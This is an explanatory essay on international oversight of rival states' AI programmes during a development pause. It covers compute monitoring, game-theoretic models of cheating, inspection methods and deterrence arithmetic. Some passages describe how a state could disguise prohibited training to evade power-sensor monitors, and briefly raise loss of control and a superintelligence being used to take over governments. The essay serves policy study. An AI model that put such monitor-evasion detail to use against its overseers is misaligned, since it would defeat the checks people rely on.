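# Monitoring versus enforcement in international oversight of rival AI programmes

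## The choice between inspecting rival AI programmes and restraining them

Under international oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), states agree to limits on their AI programmes and let someone check that they comply. Proposals differ on what should follow the check. Some would let an international agency only collect and report information. Others would let it close a data centre or remove the chips inside. No such agency yet oversees the leading AI powers, so the debate about its powers has to rely on theory, the record of arms control and hypothetical cases.

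In one such case, two rival states, A and B, agree to a pause in which both stop making their AI models more capable, while safety research may continue. To make the pause checkable, they set a training limit, which caps the computation either may use to train a single model, and create an agency to monitor compliance. Some months later, the agency finds that one of B's data centres is drawing more electricity than its declared work would explain, so B may have exceeded the limit. B denies any breach. A wants an answer soon, because if B is pulling ahead, the gap widens every week that A keeps to the pause. What is the agency allowed to do next?

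Published proposals come close to this invented case. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of such pauses, lists the plan's requirements: each side declares its chips and data centres, inspectors count and audit them, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

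### From declarations to disarmament

Monitoring is collecting information about a state's AI programme, such as electricity readings, through inspections, declarations, sensors or intelligence. Verification is using that information to judge whether the state is keeping to the agreed limit. Enforcement is penalising a violator or physically stopping the violation, rather than just reporting it.

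Arms controllers use "monitoring" and "verification" more loosely. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats information gathering as part of verification and monitoring as the means of doing it. In practice, though, the two can be assessed separately. When a US president sends an arms treaty to the Senate, the Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence community is likely to supply a separate assessment of monitoring, as *The Foreign Service Journal* (2009) describes. Monitoring concerns what the sensors will detect, while deciding whether that is enough to call a treaty verifiable is partly a political judgement.

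*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists enforcement as a component of an AI agreement separate from verification, alongside others such as benefit sharing and withdrawal conditions, and leaves it out of scope. UNIDIR states that verification cannot substitute for enforcement.

The agency's possible powers form a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe.

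| Power | What the agency does in B's case |
|---|---|
| Receive declarations | B files lists of its data centres, chips and large training runs, and the agency looks for gaps |
| Inspect | Inspectors enter the data centre, count the chips and examine records of what ran on them |
| Publish a finding | The agency tells A, or the world, that B has exceeded the limit |
| Trigger penalties by others | The finding obliges other states to act, for instance by ending chip sales to B |
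| Constrain | The agency holds B's programme below the limit, by locking chips or closing the data centre |
| Disarm | The agency removes or destroys the chips, the facility or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) |

Declarations and inspections are plainly monitoring, while penalties, constraint and disarmament are enforcement. Publishing a finding is harder to classify because it counts as reporting under the definition above, yet it harms B. UNIDIR holds that deterrence depends crucially on states wanting to avoid the disapproval of others, or the punishment that might come with it. Publication can also change what A does. In Gan's model, a government that learns of a breach in time restarts its own development whenever recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. B can therefore lose the benefit of A's restraint as soon as the finding is published,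 even if the agency does nothing to B's chips.

The line between monitoring and enforcement has long been unclear in diplomacy. In 2007 a panel of government experts, with Chinese, Russian and US members, reached consensus on a report stating that verification can "deter, detect and help to address non-compliance" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Verification in all its aspects*, 2008). Helping to address non-compliance already goes beyond monitoring.

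Choosing between a monitoring agency and an enforcing one means deciding how far responses to a violation should escalate and who acts at each step. UNIDIR concedes that a verification system can do little to deter a party that does not care about getting caught and is willing to bear the consequences. A treaty can introduce enforcement gradually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a full set of enforcement mechanisms but would begin with confidence building and transparency and add the rest in stages, on the grounds that arms control has historically developed that way.

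### Why the limits fall on compute

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Most schemes for limiting AI target compute because it is the part inspectors can see. Tens of thousands of chips in one place need a building and a power supply, whereas a departing employee can carry algorithms and research ideas out in their head. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that a project to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human performance at nearly every cognitive task, would require data centres so large that a rival's satellites and other intelligence sources could easily observe their construction.

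However, a chip count alone does not show whether B crossed the training limit. As Gan points out, a developer uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so the total shows only what B could have done. The agency also has to find out what B used the chips for, which is more intrusive than counting them.

Compute may not remain a good proxy either. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many sites, or if better algorithms cut the computation needed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. If they are right, a compute limit would only delay superintelligence, for an unknown length of time.

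### Why states race

The most obvious motive is what a state might gain by being the first to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists the possible gains as influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. It cites estimates that put the rewards of AI as high as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

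Fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, probably matters more. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for gaining such an advantage militarily. The new AI would have to bring a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, since gradual progress would give rivals time to keep up or interfere. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities can resist its enemy's demands.

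The second condition is hard to meet. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will deliver neither a reliable disarming first strike nor a perfect missile defence. Nobody could test such a strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that this may not matter, since leaders act on what they believe about the technology, and a government can race towards a capability that does not exist.

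The United States and China may not both be racing now. American rhetoric suggests a race: in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest a rush to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports, which is odd behaviour for a state in an all-out race. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, so one side's belief could be enough to start one.

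Another fear is loss of control, which means building an AI system that its makers can no longer meaningfully restrain. This fear sometimes speeds up development rather than slowing it down, as one would expect. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead so that it could later use part of that lead to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes that China would not attack before the lead became decisive, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for that purpose.

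Katzke and Futerman use a hypothetical calculation to show how fear of a rival can lead a government to risk building superintelligence. In their example, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States abstains, and considers that outcome just as bad, whether or not China keeps control of the system. A government concerned only with its own survival would therefore go ahead. That decision depends on the 20 percent figure, which is a belief about China, and inspections that convincingly brought it below 10 percent would reverse the decision. Much of the case for monitoring is that it can change such beliefs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse limits unless they can trust that others are complying too, because one-sided restraint could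 put them at a strategic disadvantage.

### Two accounts of why B might cheat

Game theory offers two standard pictures of the position A and B are in, and they call for rather different agencies.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose two countries, A and B, agree to pause AI development. If A keeps the pause, B can get ahead by cheating in secret. If A cheats, B gains by cheating too, because it avoids being left behind. A reasons the same way, so both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Abraham and colleagues model the AI race along these lines. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to managing risk. They are more likely to choose the faster pace when the benefit of coming first exceeds the perceived danger of rushing.

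In an assurance game, a state's best reply to a rival that complies is to comply too, so it cheats only if it thinks the rival is cheating. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both states comply and one in which both race, and both prefer the first. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma" and argue that a race to superintelligence has the same structure, because even the winner would face a serious risk of war along the way, of losing control of the system, and of giving whoever does control it the means to take over the winner's own government. A state that understood these risks would not want to build superintelligence if it were confident that nobody else was building it.

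In an assurance game, a trustworthy report from the agency that A is complying removes B's reason to cheat. The report only has to be good enough to keep B's confidence in A above some threshold, which is lower the worse a race looks to B. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty under these conditions would be unlikely to need enforcement at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same report gives B no reason to comply and, if anything, confirms that B could get ahead by cheating. B will comply only if it expects to lose more from getting caught than it would gain from cheating, whether the agency, other states or A impose that loss.

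Writers disagree about whether each side in the AI race must build because the other will. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that argument. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues conclude more cautiously that when the perceived dangers outweigh the first mover's prize, cooperation becomes more stable, though countries may still accelerate.

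All of these positions depend on how heavily leaders weigh the danger against the prize. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed and share their fears, and their argument is convincing for such governments. It is much weaker for others, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two states may also differ, with A seeing the pause as an escape from mutual ruin and B seeing it as a chance to get ahead. An agency that caught B over the limit would have good evidence of what B did but much poorer evidence of how B saw the pause.

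### War as an alternative, and the lack of a higher authority

A can also attack, an option that is not on the agency's ladder. In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Katzke and Futerman think that a state falling behind might strike the leader's data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Having such a limited option may make an attack more likely, because the attacker can persuade itself that full retaliation will not follow.

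Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think such a gamble would be especially likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. For the agency, this means that a finding against B is both useful and dangerous. It might reassure A by showing that the breach was small, or convince A that it has to strike while it can.

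If B were a company, a regulator could fine it, with courts and police to enforce the fine. States have no such authority above them. Rendall and colleagues write that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that this is hard to arrange beyond the borders of a sovereign state. The agency has only the powers that A and B have lent it or that stronger states exercise on its behalf, and A and B can usually withdraw the powers they lent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, and START let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Such clauses reflect the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal, but one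 will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

### What a third party would add

Two rivals can inspect each other without an international agency, as the United States and Russia did for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), each relied mainly on national technical means, such as its own satellites, and from the 1980s their treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections to confirm the data. Each government then drew its own conclusions. The test for verification in Washington was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat.

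A third party is a body that belongs to neither rival and reports to both, or to a wider group of states. In 1978 the UN General Assembly asked that disarmament agreements let the parties take part in verification either directly or through the United Nations. When rivals do without a third party, reciprocity usually limits how far the checks can go. According to UNIDIR, a party that wants to intrude deeply on others must accept equal intrusion itself. That rule still applies when there is a third party, but the third party carries out the inspections instead of the rivals.

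An inspection agency might first of all provide an impartial finding. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in a later US–Russian arms treaty and alleged that the United States had not complied. Outsiders have little reason to take a rival's accusation at face value, since it may be only a pretext for leaving. If A alone announced that B had broken the training limit, B could answer that A wanted an excuse to resume its own programme. B would find it harder to dismiss a finding from an agency whose inspectors had examined both sides. However, UNIDIR warns that a cheating state may try to use verification to claim a clean bill of health, and such a claim is more useful to the state when the agency is widely respected.

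An outside agency could help most, if it can help at all, by protecting the inspected state's secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Ideally, an inspection would reveal only whether the state had complied. An inspector employed by A would learn much more than that at B's data centre, but an agency could keep the details to itself and give A only the verdict. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, are pessimistic about AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that monitoring would expose extensive military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman answer that the very largest training projects can be distinguished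 from ordinary civilian AI, and that states could keep them physically separate from the computers their armed forces use. Even then, B would have to trust the agency's staff not to tell A what they see.

An international agency would also be cheaper than having two hostile states inspect each other, because it needs one inspectorate instead of two. Other states that would suffer from an accident or a war could help fund it. Funding matters because the quality of detection depends partly on how much the parties are willing to pay.

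However, an intermediary takes time. The response window is the time between the start of a secret advance and the point when responding no longer helps. A government that trusts its own satellites can act on a suspicion the same day. An agency has to request access, hear B's explanation, and perhaps get the agreement of a governing board that includes B's friends, so a finding that is scrupulously fair to B may reach A after the window has closed.

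## What inspectors could establish about an AI programme

To investigate B's data centre, the agency would have to do for chips roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for uranium and plutonium. The IAEA sends inspectors to civil nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material into weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the routine. A state declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors visit the declared facilities, measure the material, compare the buildings with their declared layout and install surveillance equipment. To find secret facilities, the IAEA depends on its own limited information and on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give it.

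The IAEA's powers come from two kinds of agreement. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets inspectors verify the nuclear material a state has declared. An Additional Protocol, which a state can sign as well, extends the declarations to some non-nuclear sites and makes it politically much easier to visit places the state never declared. Baker finds that safeguards agreements alone repeatedly failed to reveal secret facilities, while the two together have had no known major failure, though a programme that nobody found would not appear in the record.

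*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four questions. Has the state described its declared computing accurately? Does that computing comply with the rules? Is the state doing anything undeclared at its known data centres? Does it have hidden data centres? A state that planned to cheat would do so in whichever way the agency was least able to detect, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting that kind of cheating.

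### What a state would declare

B would first file the number and location of its AI chips and describe its large training runs. States could start exchanging this information without any new technology. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists more claims that states might want to check, including which safety tests a developer ran and how its models performed on them.

Even a dishonest declaration is useful. If the agreement requires B to list every site and every kind of work, any site or kind of work it leaves out is itself a breach, and the agency does not have to prove what the chips at an unlisted site were used for.

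States may be reluctant to disclose where their data centres are, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Records of what the chips in a data centre did are more sensitive, because they include model weights and training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests protecting them with confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets an approved program examine encrypted data and release only a result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Existing versions of confidential computing are probably hackable, though, and a state would have far more reason to attack them than the partners in the pilot did.

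### Checking the declaration

Inspectors could visit B's data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) says such visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them. It also describes a remote alternative in which each chip responds to signals from servers at known places, and the delay in its response shows roughly how far away it is. B would not have to accept visits under this method, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

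To find out what B did with the chips, the agency could keep accounts in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). B declares the jobs its chips ran, the agency verifies as many as it can, and the unexplained remainder has to be too small for a prohibited training run. Suppose the data centre has 50,000 chips and the agency examines 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours. If it can account for 95 percent of them, the other 5.4 million equal 2,500 chips running non-stop for 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale AI development, so a gap of 5 percent could be too large.

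The agency could narrow the gap by rerunning samples of the declared work and comparing the results. It would need computers that both sides trust not to leak B's code and weights, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless makes a facility with such computers central to its scheme. Both sides would vet the building and its hardware, and the facility would check records supplied by small verification devices in ordinary data centres.

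Electricity meters provide less precise evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that an inspector who knows how much energy reaches a data centre can estimate how much computation it performed, but perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. In B's case, inspectors could use the unexplained electricity to estimate how much extra computation the chips did, but not to determine whether it was forbidden.

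Some of the best evidence may come from B's own staff. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three informants shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for $415 million in 2016. This precedent is of limited use because a state, unlike a bank, can imprison an employee for talking. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, so that staff don't have to find a way to contact them.

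### Searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors can establish these things only if they know which buildings to visit. The research organisation Epoch AI has catalogued large AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch has identified facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so a government search should find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, though knowing the owner does not always reveal the building. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

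Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. If better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, a cheating state can use a smaller site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before monitoring of known sites or control of new chips does.

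*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes relying mainly on tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. That would still take a lot of searching, and the number of these chips grows each year that states delay an agreement.

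Inspectors can learn little about a suspicious building they have no right to enter. One example is the safeguards text that the IAEA's board approved in November 2026 for a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia. According to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, which carries a Reuters report, inspectors may go anywhere on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there. The text allows enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material, only at covered sites. But Saudi Arabia has not signed the Additional Protocol, and the text does not allow snap inspections at undeclared locations.

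The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the outcome "very satisfactory" and said that Saudi Arabia had voluntarily agreed to additional verification measures, according to Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement*. Voluntary measures are most likely to lapse when inspectors become suspicious and need them. If B accepted the same terms for AI, it would have to admit inspectors to its listed data centres within a day, but the agency could not insist on inspecting an unlisted warehouse nearby.

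Syria shows how long an undeclared site can remain in dispute. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria secretly built a reactor, which Israel destroyed in a 2007 airstrike. An IAEA investigation dating back to 2011 found Syria in non-compliance. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia welcomes UN nuclear watchdog’s decision to end Syria nuclear probe* reports that the IAEA's board closed the case only in September 2026, after a new government had led inspectors to key sites.

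### Telling training from permitted work

At a known site, the agency has to distinguish prohibited training from permitted work on the same chips. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said that doing so from power consumption would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state tried to hide the training. Experiments in 2026 give some reason for optimism, at least for individual chips.

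In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip periodically updates the model's weights, which causes a brief dip in power. An external probe also avoids relying on the chip's own power readings, which the operator's software could forge.

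The researchers then disguised the training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a test for the power dip raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so concealment would use up some of the time B was trying to gain.

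In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor only on the declared work and had it flag anything different, so he did not have to guess how a cheat would disguise its training. In tests on one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

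However, these alarms show only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly during harmless, undeclared non-AI work. The monitor can also miss hidden training, without raising any alarm, if the recording of permitted work it relies on is contaminated with training. An agency would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training.

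Neither experiment shows that the method works on a data centre. Kimpson used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and most of the 8.8 hours were idle time. If 10,000 chips each raised alarms independently at his rate, inspectors would face about 27,000 alarms a day. A better system might respond only when many chips raised alarms together, since a large training run occupies many chips at once. Kimpson and colleagues have also detected hidden training in simulated data-centre power readings, but readings from a real data centre serving many models would be much messier.

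Inspectors could also monitor the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the data entering and leaving a cluster for later checking, though the design is still schematic. Limiting the connections would be simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. The outside links can carry answers to users' questions but are too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could check this arrangement without reading any of B's code.

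### How soon the tools could be ready

Five studies written between 2023 and 2025 give broadly similar accounts of what inspectors could use immediately and what would have to wait.

| Study | Available early | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Inspection methods adapted from nuclear arms control | Private, secure and affordable ways to check chips |
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, customs and financial records, and site visits where states allow them | Chips that report their location or unauthorised use |
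| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Physical inspections, immediately | Most other methods, which need years of research |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Security features in chips, network taps and power sensors |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on states that pool AI resources | Checks on data-centre computing, verifiable after five years of serious effort |

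Researchers disagree mostly about how hard the remaining work is. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms improve quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, and could then fit it to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no comparable date and says cheats will probably be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

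These are expert judgements about equipment that mostly does not exist yet, and the five years begin only once governments make the effort. A pause agreed in a crisis would therefore have to start with visits, cameras and interviews. Baker's history is somewhat encouraging, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. He recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly if the political will appears.

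### Plan A's inspection scheme

Plan A, the July 2026 pause scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, shows what a nearly complete system might look like. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips and move them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side may send auditors. Other auditors watch the chip factories to make sure new chips go to whitesites too. Chip buyers would also have to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

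Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that its planners expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. That is far above the 78 percent that Epoch matched to an owner, but the two governments could demand customer records that Epoch never saw. The planners assume that a cheating state hides the other 1.5 percent of chips and uses them to train military AI. Worldwide, 1.5 percent is about 300,000 chips, though a single country would be hiding a share of its own smaller stock. The planners calculate that the cheating state would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate is probably the most fragile in the scheme, because a big improvement in algorithms would shorten the time needed and nobody could inspect for that.

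The same post says that the technology for monitoring whitesites could be ready in one to two years. The critic Dave Friedman doubts this. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he notes that the project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. He adds that the two states would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He is right that this falls short of the "trustless" agreement its supporters describe. One to two years is also close to the estimate for retrofitting a single device, and a working system would surely take longer.

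### From an alarm to a verdict

Suppose the agency's monitoring raises an alarm about B. The chance that B has really cheated depends on how likely cheating was beforehand (*p*), how often the monitoring detects real cheating (*d*) and how often it wrongly flags a compliant site (*f*):

chance of cheating after an alarm = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 sites, 100 (5 percent) are cheating. Monitoring detects 80 percent of the cheats but also flags 10 percent of the 1,900 compliant sites, so it raises 80 correct alarms and 190 false ones. Only about 30 percent of the alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1 percent, there are 19 false alarms, and about 81 percent of all alarms are correct.

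When monitoring raises no alarm, the chance that a site is cheating falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, whichever false-alarm rate applies. Monitoring can therefore be good at reassuring A even if it is bad at proving that B has cheated.

If the agency tests the 270 flagged sites again, with the first set of error rates and a method whose mistakes are independent of the first, it flags 64 of the cheats and 19 of the compliant sites. About 77 percent of the sites flagged twice are therefore cheating. But requiring two alarms misses 36 of the original 100 cheats, compared with 20 when one alarm was enough. The mistakes also may not be independent, since an unusual but lawful job could trigger both a power sensor and a network monitor.

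Alarms that are wrong seven times in ten are tolerable if they lead only to another visit, but if the agency closes a data centre after each one, seven in ten closures will punish a state that had kept its word. How sure the agency should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If wrongly closing a data centre does as much harm as ignoring a real violation, the agency should act when cheating is more likely than not. If wrongful action is four times as harmful, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure, and even the better monitoring in this example barely meets that threshold. It would need to be much surer before an attack that could start a war. An agency with power to use force therefore needs better evidence than one that only reports, and collecting that evidence uses up some of the time available to respond.

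The starting estimate also matters, and governments will disagree about it. With the 10 percent false-alarm rate, a government in A that already thought B had a 50 percent chance of cheating would become 89 percent sure after one alarm. An ally of B that started at 1 percent would reach only 7 percent, even though both had reasoned correctly from the same data. Better sensors would narrow this gap but not remove it.

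### Reporting the finding

Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which starts an investigation without implying that the state has broken its agreement. B might have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the agency first ask B for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks. The agency could then demand a temporary shutdown of the chips or impose a partial penalty, both of which are enforcement.

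A refusal to cooperate can count against a state, as it does in nuclear inspections. The agency would also have to decide whether the state's government was responsible or a company had acted alone. One approach is to require governments to report violations on their own territory and to treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity.

The IAEA's board of governors, made up of member states, votes on cases of apparent non-compliance, and the agency leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Even the inspectors' technical judgement is open to political suspicion. When Grossi praised the text of the US deal with Saudi Arabia, he was running for UN secretary-general and needed the support or acquiescence of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States. His candidacy does not make his assessment wrong, but a rival government could easily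 use such a connection to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

Referral to the Security Council would be even weaker for an AI pause between the United States and China. Both are permanent members, so whichever one the agency accused could veto any action by the Council.

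## How monitoring alone could deter cheating

If the Security Council cannot act on the agency's finding against B, the finding matters only if some state decides to. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem when governments were debating a ban on nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, he asked what would happen after detection.

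*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the responses to a detected violation that Iklé considered. He expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might care more about its other policies than about a breach that had already happened. The remaining options were military. "Restorative" measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement, while punitive measures go further, for example through a military build-up that leaves the violator worse off in the long run. Iklé doubted that restoration would deter much. He summed up the problem as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a state that cheats either gets away with it or ends up where it would have been anyway.

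When the agency can only monitor, the rival, A, is the state most likely to act. This has some advantages, since A has the most to lose from B's cheating and needs to convince only itself. Roberts observes that states rarely join in punishing a violation that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance. Allies may also doubt the evidence, as many did when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

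But A's most obvious response is to restart its own AI development, and Iklé thought such restorative measures were too weak. Whether the threat of a restart would deter B from breaking an AI pause depends on how bad a renewed race would be for B.

### The cheat's gamble

Gan models this situation as a game between a leader, A, and a follower, B, six months behind. At a review date, each decides whether to keep the pause or secretly advance. Each outcome has the same payoff for both countries.

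| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | Both get 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A advances** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI, the cost of development and an assumed risk of catastrophe, which is highest when both countries race. They form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if neither raced.

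Now suppose the agency may discover B's advance in time for A to respond. A can restart, which leads to the race and gives it 1.0, or keep waiting, which gives it 0.6. It restarts, so B also gets 1.0. If the agency finds nothing in time, B gets 3.2. B therefore has no reason to cheat if the chance of timely detection, *p*, satisfies

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

The solution is *p* ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. B can be deterred even if the agency probably won't catch it, because B would lose more than twice as much by getting caught (1.5) as it would gain from a successful breakout (0.7).

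In Iklé's account, a caught cheat ends up "even", but in this model B ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had complied, because a race is dangerous and expensive for B too. B is therefore deterred by its own dislike of the race. If B valued the race at 2.3 instead of 1.0, the agency would need a 78 percent chance of catching it in time. If B thought the race as good as the pause, only certain detection would deter it. Threatening to restart the race is therefore a poor deterrent against a government that dismisses the dangers of AI.

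To turn the 32 percent into a requirement for inspectors, Gan measures monitoring in findings per month. If the agency discovers an ongoing breach at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance that it does so within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Requiring that chance to be high enough to deter B gives

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

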